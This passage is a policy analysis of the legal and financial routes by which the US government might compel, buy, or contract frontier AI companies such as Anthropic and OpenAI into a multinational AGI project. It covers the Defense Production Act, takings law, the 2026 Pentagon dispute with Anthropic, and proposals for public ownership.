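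The reach of these powers depends on what the government asks for. Rozenshtein distinguishes a demand for an existing product on new terms from a demand for a new product. Suppose the Pentagon wants Claude without the usage restrictions in Anthropic's contract. The government can argue that the model is the same file with the same abilities, and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic can reply that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein finds both arguments respectable but thinks the sweeping language about allocation "arguably tilts in the government's direction."

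If the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused, the retrained model would look much more like a new product. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, although the department can direct otherwise. The government's best reply is that the act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology. Some agencies also read the act as covering products a company does not ordinarily make, but James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the military's highest court, objects that Congress would have had to say so clearly.

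Rozenshtein discusses priority access, contractual limits and retraining. The table extends the same reasoning to other things that a joint project might want.

| Demand on Anthropic | Closest existing product | Government's position under Title I |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for the project before other customers | The ordinary service | Strong |
| Claude without contractual limits on use | The ordinary service on new terms | Contested, leaning toward the government |
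| A copy of Claude on US defense systems | Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies | Contested |
| A copy of Claude under a foreign government's control | Perhaps none | Untested |
| Claude retrained to the project's specifications | None | Weak |
| Training methods and help with the next model | None | Very weak |

The last row matters most to a joint project. The act's definition of "materials" includes technical information, but only information ancillary to using the materials. That might cover a manual for running Claude, but it would be a stretch to apply it to the records of how Anthropic trained the model.

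### The act's expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. The act lapsed on September 30, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a law passed that November revived it until January 30, 2026. Congress later extended it to September 30, 2026.

In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would renew the Defense Production Act until September 30, 2031. The bill would also limit priority orders to a presidentially declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would be a modest restraint, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

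Congress passed a short extension instead. The draft text, Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and changed nothing else in the act. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the DPA among the laws that the stopgap extended. The Senate passed the measure 90–6 and the House 370–48, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that it became law in early September. The act was therefore still in force, otherwise unamended, on December 5, six days before it was due to expire. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that senators were still negotiating the next stopgap on December 3.

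A few provisions of the DPA never expire, including the section on voluntary agreements and the one that shields companies from liability when they obey a DPA order. A joint project that relied on the companies' agreement would therefore survive a lapse in the act, but one that relied on compulsory orders might not. Congress has been renewing the power to issue those orders for a few months at a time, so a foreign partner planning a ten-year program should not rely heavily on it.

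### What a president cannot do alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorized the seizure. Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

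Two statutes permitted seizures in 1952, but Truman had not met their conditions. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act, which allowed the president to requisition property until Congress let it lapse in 1953. The other, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still law. It allows the president to take over and run a company's plant if the company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the US armed forces or atomic energy program. This power would suit a shell factory better than an AI company, because the AI company's most valuable staff could leave. The exclusivity requirement also makes the section a poor basis for a project with other countries. Any seizure would also raise the question of compensation.

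Signing a treaty would not add to the president's powers over private companies. Before *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had tried to make state courts obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to comply, but held that the president could not turn that duty into domestic law by himself when the treaties did not do so and Congress had not acted. If the United States promised Claude to Britain, Congress would probably have to pass a law before an American court would order Anthropic to deliver it.

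Even where a statute exists, courts may read it narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, they expect Congress to have clearly authorized any power of vast economic or political importance that an agency or president claims. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court applied the doctrine when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The DPA is less vulnerable to this than many statutes because Congress plainly meant it to direct private industry. But ordering a trillion-dollar company to share its technology with eight foreign governments would be very different from ordering a manufacturer to fill tank orders first.

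The First Amendment may protect the companies too. If choosing how to train a model is like an editor's choice of what to print, an order to retrain it would force the company to express values it rejects. Lawyers disagree about this. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The argument is much weaker against an order to deliver an unchanged model, because the company would have to sell the model but not change its content.

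The members of a joint project might also want to keep its methods secret from everyone else. The Atomic Energy Act offers a model. It treats information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as "restricted data" from the moment someone conceives it, even if that person works for a private company, has no government contract, and has never seen a government secret. A similar law for AI could bar a frontier company from publishing a training method or explaining it to staff without security clearance.

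The nuclear rule has been seriously tested against press freedom once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the restriction was constitutional. AI research would raise harder cases, because the same training method might improve both a weapons program and a tutoring service.

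The Atomic Energy Act also shows that secrecy can hinder sharing with allies. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, but the 1946 act cut Britain off from American nuclear information. Congress did not permit full cooperation on weapons until 1958. A secrecy law for AI would need to allow sharing with the joint project's members from the beginning, or it could block the transfers the project was meant to enable.

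### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most direct test of these powers began as a contract dispute. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

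On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier it considers dangerous. He said he might instead use the DPA to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats rested on opposite premises, that Claude was dangerous and that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

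The government chose to exclude Anthropic. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He signed a formal determination on March 3, based on a risk assessment written by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

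Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that one designation rested on a procurement law for national security systems and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to an appeals court. In March, the district court in California temporarily blocked the first designation along with the wider orders. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second while it considered the case.

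On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the procurement law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. Anthropic had presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

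That ruling favored the government on two points. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. It also rejected Anthropic's *Youngstown* argument, because the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked the power to tell agencies to stop using a product. A president needs much less authority to stop buying from one AI company, as Trump did, than to take over steel companies, as Truman did.

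On September 25, however, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude's continued use. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had suggested that unpredictable models and a lack of trust in the supplier might be reason enough. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision.

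On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

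Supporters of the Pentagon think the dispute is about who controls the armed forces. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but should not embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. This is a reasonable worry about any supplier that an army depends on, and it would also apply to a joint project. A government that would not accept two restrictions from an American company would have to let foreign governments vote on how it used the project's models.

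The dispute also shows that exclusion does little to make a company share its technology. Anthropic told the California court that restoring the government's measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A president could threaten such losses to push a company into a joint project, but a company that accepted them would keep its models, and the government would lose access to them. Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the threat. The California decision suggests that a company punished for staying out could win in court if it showed that officials were punishing its public criticism. A company that had only declined a contract would have a weaker First Amendment claim.

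Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the DPA, so no court has decided whether Title I covers the contractual limits on a model, let alone its weights or training. Rozenshtein observed at the time that a credible threat can work without litigation, and other leading companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. This suggests that the threat of compulsion works best against companies that do not object strongly.

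### The restriction on Fable 5

In June 2026, the government showed that it could quickly interrupt the public's access to a model. Anthropic had kept its most capable model, Mythos, from general release because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software, but had made a version of Mythos 5, called Fable 5, for the public. According to The Cairo Review, the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5 because it believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

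Anthropic, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision about whether the company could release the model. The Cairo Review considers it unclear who had the authority to decide, and expects this uncertainty to lead to demands for a formal review process. It also suggests that cloud companies could become regulators of a sort, because they host the models and see how customers use them.

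The restriction suggests that Washington could help keep models that compete with a joint project off the market. It also gives allies a reason to want their own copies of the shared model. If Japan's access ran through an American cloud company, American officials might interrupt it in an afternoon, perhaps based on secret evidence. Forethought's plan to spread data centers among the founding members would reduce this risk, but only if the members could also obtain the model's weights.

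### Sending a company's technology abroad

The government has considerable power to stop frontier companies from sharing technology with foreigners. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. But a license only permits the export. If Anthropic were licensed to send Claude's weights to London and chose not to, export law could not make it send them.

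The DPA is the law that could most plausibly be used to compel such a transfer. Its definition of national defense includes military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation. Under arrangements with more than a dozen allies, the Pentagon can also seek priority treatment from American companies for those allies' defense orders. A British order for computing time or access to Claude might qualify if the Pentagon sponsored it as part of a defense program. An order for a civilian research project would be harder to fit into the definition.

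Delivering the weights to Britain would go well beyond such an order, because Anthropic could not reliably get them back and, as the California court noted, its limits on use are purely contractual. An unwilling company would therefore probably ask for an emergency court order before handing over the weights.

The government would also have to keep compelling transfers. As the court found, Anthropic cannot update an installed Claude the way a software company patches a program. It trains a new model and replaces the old one. A partner that received one model under a DPA order would need another order for the next, and the company could sue over each order.

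### Bills before Congress

Congress could remove many of these doubts by passing a law that expressly named AI models and foreign partners. The main bills of 2026 focus on safety instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

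The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government the most power inside the companies. It would place government evaluators there, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. The evaluators would be useful to a joint project because they would have access without a company's invitation. The power to limit capability growth could also support a treaty that prohibited frontier training outside the project.

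The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show warning signs listed in the bill, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A US president could sign a treaty to enforce such a ban internationally. A treaty to build superintelligence jointly would conflict with the ban unless Congress made an exception.

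None of these proposals is a plan to make a company give its weights or its staff's knowledge to a shared project. The Cairo Review reported that a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "nationalization" as a possible response to superintelligence, and read this as early contingency planning. Bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new House, but Trump will still be able to veto what it passes.

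## What would buying a frontier company, or part of one, cost and achieve?

If Congress passed a law that let the government take over Anthropic, the government would still have to pay the owners. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at fair market value, the price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. They base the amount on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so the former shareholders would receive nothing extra if Claude later helped the United States win a war.

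A listed company has a market price, but that price may change sharply within a day. On November 19, its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion just before noon and roughly $1.75 trillion at the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Because the time of day could change the price by about $260 billion, a court would probably use an average over some period. It would also try to disregard any change in the price that the takeover plan had caused. Officials therefore couldn't pay less by making public statements that lowered the share price first, provided the company could show how much of the fall they had caused.

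The Supreme Court decided how to value a seized business in several cases arising from the Second World War. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry for several years and offered to pay rent for the plant. The Court held that it also owed something for the customers the laundry had lost. A government that takes a building normally owes nothing for the business inside, because the owner can move it, but Kimball had no way to serve its customers while the Army held the plant. If Washington ran Anthropic for two years and then gave it back, it would likewise have to pay for the customers who had switched to OpenAI. The Court also said that owners get nothing for personal attachment to their property, a loss it called part of "the burden of common citizenship." Anthropic's founders might refuse to sell at any price, but they would still get only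 the market value of their shares.

Two other cases concern losses and wartime prices. The government seized the country's coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Court made it pay one mining company for $2,241 of losses caused by the government's wage decisions. Four justices reasoned that a government that runs a business must bear the losses as an owner would. A seized AI company's losses could be very large, because its chip rent would continue even if its customers left. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government had requisitioned a tugboat after its own wartime demand had raised the price of tugs, and the Court ruled 5–4 that it didn't have to pay for that increase. The government could similarly ask a court to deduct whatever its own urgent need for Claude had added to Anthropic's value. The deduction would probably be small because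 most of Anthropic's customers are commercial.

### Taking the secrets without the company

A joint project might want only a frontier company's weights and training methods, which the company protects as trade secrets. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that companies often have no other legal protection for them. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents do not cover abstract ideas such as a new algorithm. But the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as private property under the Takings Clause.

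Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides in order to register them. For some years the law guaranteed that such data would stay secret. The Court held that the agency could not use data from those years to approve competitors' products without paying Monsanto. If Anthropic showed its training methods to government evaluators under a similar guarantee, and officials passed them to a joint project, the company would have a strong claim to compensation. Its claim would be weaker if the law had required from the beginning that companies licensed to train frontier models share their methods with the project. Even then, as Musser notes, some scholars think the government cannot lawfully require companies to give up property rights in exchange for a license.

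Courts first ask whether a regulation of this kind has wiped out all economically beneficial use of the property. If it hasn't, they apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing the owner's economic loss, the interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and whether the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure. If the government copied Claude's weights for a joint project, Anthropic could still sell Claude, so the *Penn Central* test would apply. Anthropic's loss would be small if the partners used their copy only for research in a sealed facility, and very large if they offered the same service for free.

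A leak would be worse, because public disclosure ends a trade secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One applied the rule for property that loses all its value, while the other thought that rule covered only land but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. Musser knows of no other case in which a court threw out a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation, and considers this area of law unpredictable.

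Congress could limit the uncertainty by providing a way to pay. In *Monsanto*, the Court approved a system that sent disputes about the value of the data to arbitration first. It also refused to stop the agency from using the data, since the company could sue for money afterward. A law with similar arbitration would let a joint project start work before the price was settled.

The government sometimes owes nothing for property lost in an emergency. As Japanese forces approached Manila in 1941, the US Army blew up oil terminals there. It paid for the oil it had used, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that it didn't have to pay for the terminals. A president who deleted a dangerous model to prevent a catastrophe might rely on this case. Handing the model to allies would be more like using the oil, which the Army did pay for.

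### Claims by foreign investors

Some foreign shareholders could also seek international arbitration. Many investment treaties let a company from one country bring a claim directly against another member's government, and American treaties usually require prompt payment of market value for an expropriation. The 2003 free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore contains such terms, so GIC, the Singaporean fund that owns part of Anthropic, could probably use it. The United States has no comparable treaty with the United Arab Emirates or Qatar. Its 1953 treaty with Japan requires just compensation, but if the United States took over OpenAI and underpaid SoftBank, Japan's government would have to bring the case itself.

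An investor can't collect twice for the same loss, so these claims would add little to the total cost if American courts had already awarded market value. They would matter more if Congress paid less than that, because American law would be no defense against them. Washington could invoke the Singapore agreement's exception for essential security interests, which leaves each side considerable freedom to decide what its security requires. But this would put it in a dispute with governments whose cooperation it might want for the joint project, so it would be better to settle with SoftBank before asking Japan to sign.

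### The price

The cost of a stake is easy to calculate once the buyer has chosen a valuation:

price = share bought × company value × (1 + premium)

Buying half of Anthropic at its first-day closing value, with a 30% premium, would cost 0.5 × $1.75 trillion × 1.3, or about $1.14 trillion. The table shows the same calculation for other stakes. OpenAI's figure comes from its November funding round. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The figure from the round is less reliable than a stock market price because investors bought less than 1% of the company.

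| Share bought | Anthropic, no premium | Anthropic, 30% premium | OpenAI, no premium | OpenAI, 30% premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,750 billion | $2,275 billion | $1,250 billion | $1,625 billion |
| 50% | $875 billion | $1,138 billion | $625 billion | $813 billion |
| 5% | $88 billion | $114 billion | $63 billion | $81 billion |

In fiscal year 2025, the US government spent roughly $900 billion on national defense and ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion. Buying Anthropic alone, without a premium, would cost nearly as much as that deficit and almost twice the defense budget. Buying both companies with a premium would cost $3.9 trillion. A 5% stake in each would be more manageable, at $150 billion in total without a premium, but that is still about a sixth of the defense budget.

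A state that buys a frontier company by agreement might have to pay more than the market price. Companies that buy a whole listed firm often pay a premium of 20% to 40%, because the shareholders who haven't yet sold tend to be those who think their shares are worth more. The law of takings doesn't require this premium, so taking all of Anthropic by law would save about $525 billion compared with buying it at a 30% premium. That saving could disappear if a hostile takeover drove out the staff.

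Even a small stake would be hard to buy on the open market. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in its offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). A 5% stake is about 900 million shares, four-fifths as many as Anthropic sold. Buying that many on the Nasdaq would push the price up sharply. A government would do better to negotiate with Anthropic for new shares or with Amazon and Google for some of theirs.

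Taxpayers' eventual gain or loss would depend on the purchase price, the interest on any borrowing, and what the company was worth after the takeover. Borrowing $1.75 trillion at 4% interest would cost $70 billion a year. In return, the government would own a company with income and a great deal of cash, including most of the $119.5 billion from its recent share sales. The company has also promised to spend nearly $900 billion on compute.

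### What a stake would give the government

Shares normally carry a right to income and a right to vote, but a deal can separate the two. The US government got its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel through CHIPS Act grants, which Congress created in 2022 to support American chip factories. According to Washington Examiner's *List*, the government converted the grants into shares in August 2025 and became Intel's largest shareholder. But it took no board seat and agreed to vote as the board recommends, with a few exceptions. According to Fortune (2026), the deal also removed clawback and profit-sharing terms from an earlier $2.2 billion grant. The government gave up some conditions on Intel's behavior and gained a chance to profit if the shares rose.

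The US Steel deal of June 2025 gave the US government control but no income. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company for about $15 billion, it agreed to give the government a golden share, a token holding with a veto over named decisions. The president can block US Steel from moving its headquarters or production abroad, cutting promised investment or closing certain plants early. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration threatened to use its rights.

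A golden share in OpenAI could carry a veto over selling the company, moving it abroad or releasing a dangerous model. It would cost almost nothing because it would pay no dividends. But Nippon Steel accepted a golden share in U.S. Steel because it needed the government's approval for the merger, and officials would have to find something that OpenAI needed as badly. A veto could also stop OpenAI from selling its weights to a rival of the joint project, but it could not make OpenAI's researchers train a model for the project.

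| Arrangement | Income for the government | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from particular sales | Some of the revenue | None from the payment itself |
| Small passive stake, as in Intel | Any dividends, and gains if the shares rise | Very little |
| Golden share, as in US Steel | None | Veto over named decisions |
| Half of the voting shares | Half of any dividends | Power to block many decisions |
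| The whole company | All profits | All corporate decisions |

The first arrangement already exists in the chip industry. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* notes that the US government owns no stake in Nvidia or AMD, but receives part of the revenue from their chip sales to China in exchange for allowing those sales.

A company's structure can also limit how much control a large stake gives. To control Anthropic, the government would have to acquire the founders' special share as well as ordinary stock, or persuade Congress to cancel that share's votes. At OpenAI, it would need the foundation's power to appoint the board. Even if the government owned all of either company, it would still be renting much of the compute.

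### Would the staff stay?

A takeover transfers a company's shares, but its employees can leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier company, imagines how employees might respond if the government forced Anthropic to retrain Claude. At first nobody quits, but people stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves and take twice as long to deliver the new model. Then three or four senior researchers leave within a month, probably including those who work on the model's values. Their colleagues have to reorganize, investors mark the company down, and employees who stayed for the money see their shares lose value. In this scenario, the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

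The scenario is invented, but evidence supports parts of it. Many leading researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. The board reinstated him within days. Workers also leave after ordinary acquisitions. J. Daniel Kim's *Predictable Exodus*, a study of American technology startups, found that 33% of the workers in acquired firms left within a year, compared with 12% of similar workers the buyers had hired in the usual way.

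Higher pay might persuade more researchers to stay. Paying 500 key researchers $20 million each would cost the government $10 billion a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion market value. If half of that value depends on models the company has yet to build, and a badly managed takeover halved the chance of building them, the government would lose nearly $440 billion. Generous pay would therefore be a sensible precaution. Civil service salaries are far too low for this, but Congress could exempt a government-owned company from the usual limits, as it has for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company whose chief executive earns millions of dollars a year.

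Pay would have less effect on researchers who are already rich, and the project's purpose may matter more to them. A researcher might leave a military program but stay for an international effort to develop AI safely. Others might stay because they had nowhere better to go, particularly if the partner states banned frontier training outside the project. They could still retire or do mediocre work. jhallard points out that Meta hired star researchers from its rivals at enormous salaries and still failed to catch up. A government assembling a team could fail in the same way, but researchers who left Anthropic might also be unable to recreate it elsewhere.

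This obstacle could shrink as companies automate their research. jhallard suggests that a company dependent on 200 irreplaceable researchers would break under pressure, whereas one with 15 executives overseeing automated research would resemble a defense contractor, which governments have long experience of managing. On this view, a government that waited could take control without losing much. It would have to accept private control of frontier AI in the meantime, and nobody knows how long that would be.

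### The ownership proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders's plan would transfer the most ownership. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a single tax on any AI company with yearly sales above $200 million. Each company would pay by giving half of its stock to a public fund. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate their AI work from the rest. A seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to oppose decisions it thought would harm the public.

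Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay everyone in the country around $1,000 a year at first (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). Half of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth only $1.5 trillion, so most of this value must come from other companies. The payments are doubtful because they would take 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, and the fund could not sell its shares. The money would have to come from dividends, but Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies don't make a profit.

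Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the plan is a taking without compensation, even if Sanders calls it a tax. If a tax could consist of half a company and control over its decisions, he argues, Congress could take half of someone's house in the same way. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York law made a landlord accept a small cable television installation on her building. The Court's later decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) also supports him, because it held that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it.

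Defenders of the bill could reply that Congress has broad power to tax companies. Their case would be stronger if the law set a tax in dollars and let companies choose to pay in shares. But a tax of half a company's value would still invite a legal challenge, and few companies could pay it in cash. If Somin is right, the government would owe shareholders the value of the stock it took, so a fund meant to raise trillions of dollars would instead cost that much.

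President Trump also wants a public stake, mainly as an investment. On June 5, he said that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. In July, Altman was reported to have suggested that OpenAI and the other leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US sovereign fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). The government would owe no compensation because the shares would be a gift. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation and weak profits.

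In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that if the two companies fail financially, their research operations should become national laboratories and their data centers should run like public utilities. Compensating shareholders would then cost little, since their shares would be worth little. The US government did something similar in 2009, when it took about 61% of General Motors during its bankruptcy. The government invested roughly $50 billion and eventually lost about $11 billion.

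Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers civil service salaries and let anyone who objects go elsewhere. That makes sense if the crash has left other companies unable to hire those researchers. If Google could still hire them, it would probably get the best ones. But the crash has not come. Three months after their article appeared, investors were still eager to buy Anthropic's shares.

None of these plans has given the government part of OpenAI or Anthropic, and Sanders's bill is very unlikely to pass before it expires in January. The administration has continued to buy into other companies, and by December 1 it had stakes in 41 (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Nvidia might be next. Trump told the New York Post in November that he had thought about a stake in Nvidia but had not raised it with the company (Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering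 a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). At Nvidia's recent value of $3.6 trillion, a stake as large as the one in Intel would be worth about $356 billion. In July, Fortune put the government's investments in corporate stakes at $27 billion.

The policy may outlast Trump. Progressives are already considering how to use federal stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026). A future president might inherit shares in several of the companies that a joint project would need. If those shares came on the same terms as the government's stake in Intel, they would give that president money but little influence over what the companies do.

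### Selling shares to the world

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, proposes shared ownership as a substitute for a shared laboratory. Under the plan in his paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), one or more private companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, while people, funds and states around the world bought their shares. Britain and Japan, for example, would then profit from American AI without having to merge their programs with it. The companies would keep their staff, suppliers and methods, so no American president would need to promise these to another country.

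Bostrom thinks this would be easier than creating a new international organization because company law and stock markets already exist. It could also reduce the fear that drives states to race, because a country that owned part of the leading company would lose less if that company won and would have a reason not to sabotage it. Anthropic's listing has moved the world a little closer to this model, since foreign investors can now buy its shares through an ordinary broker. Investors from the United Arab Emirates helped lead OpenAI's latest funding round, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

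One objection is that the sellers would become extremely rich. The share price already includes much of what investors hope AGI will be worth, so a state that buys late would pay that amount to the founders and early backers. Governments could tax these gains, but most of the tax would go to the United States. Poor countries would also struggle to take part, because half of Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about $180 per person worldwide, which is several months' income for many of the poorest people.

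Foreign shareholders would also have little control, because founders like Anthropic's could outvote them all. A company could change this by selling shares with full voting rights and reserving board seats for foreign members, but the US government might then block the sale on security grounds. Even a foreign state with a vote would have no right to a copy of the model's weights. If its relations with Washington broke down, it could lose access to the model and be unable to sell its shares, much as Russia lost the use of about $300 billion in reserves that Western governments froze in 2022.

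Open global investment therefore suits states that mainly want a share of the wealth. A state that fears American military power would want a copy of the model, or at least a veto over its use. A treaty could reduce the risk to foreign investors by guaranteeing them the market value of their shares if the US government seized the company. The government could pay this compensation without the researchers' cooperation.

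## Can contracts bring companies into a shared project?

A government that cannot seize a frontier company, or doesn't want to pay for one, can hire it under a contract. Anthropic's founders and shareholders, for example, would keep the company, and the member states of a joint project would pay it to train a model for them. Its researchers would keep working for the employer they chose. If the company signed before other governments did, the president would also have something definite to offer them.

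### Two designs

Forethought's plan is the most detailed and includes a draft treaty. An organization called "Intelsat for AGI" would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and each would invest in proportion to its share.

| Holder | Share of equity | What it carries |
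|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Profits and votes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Profits and votes |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models, half split equally and half by population | 10% | Profits |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Profits; votes only for countries |

Companies could buy part of the last block but would get no votes. The draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion. Forethought expects the work to attract companies because the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

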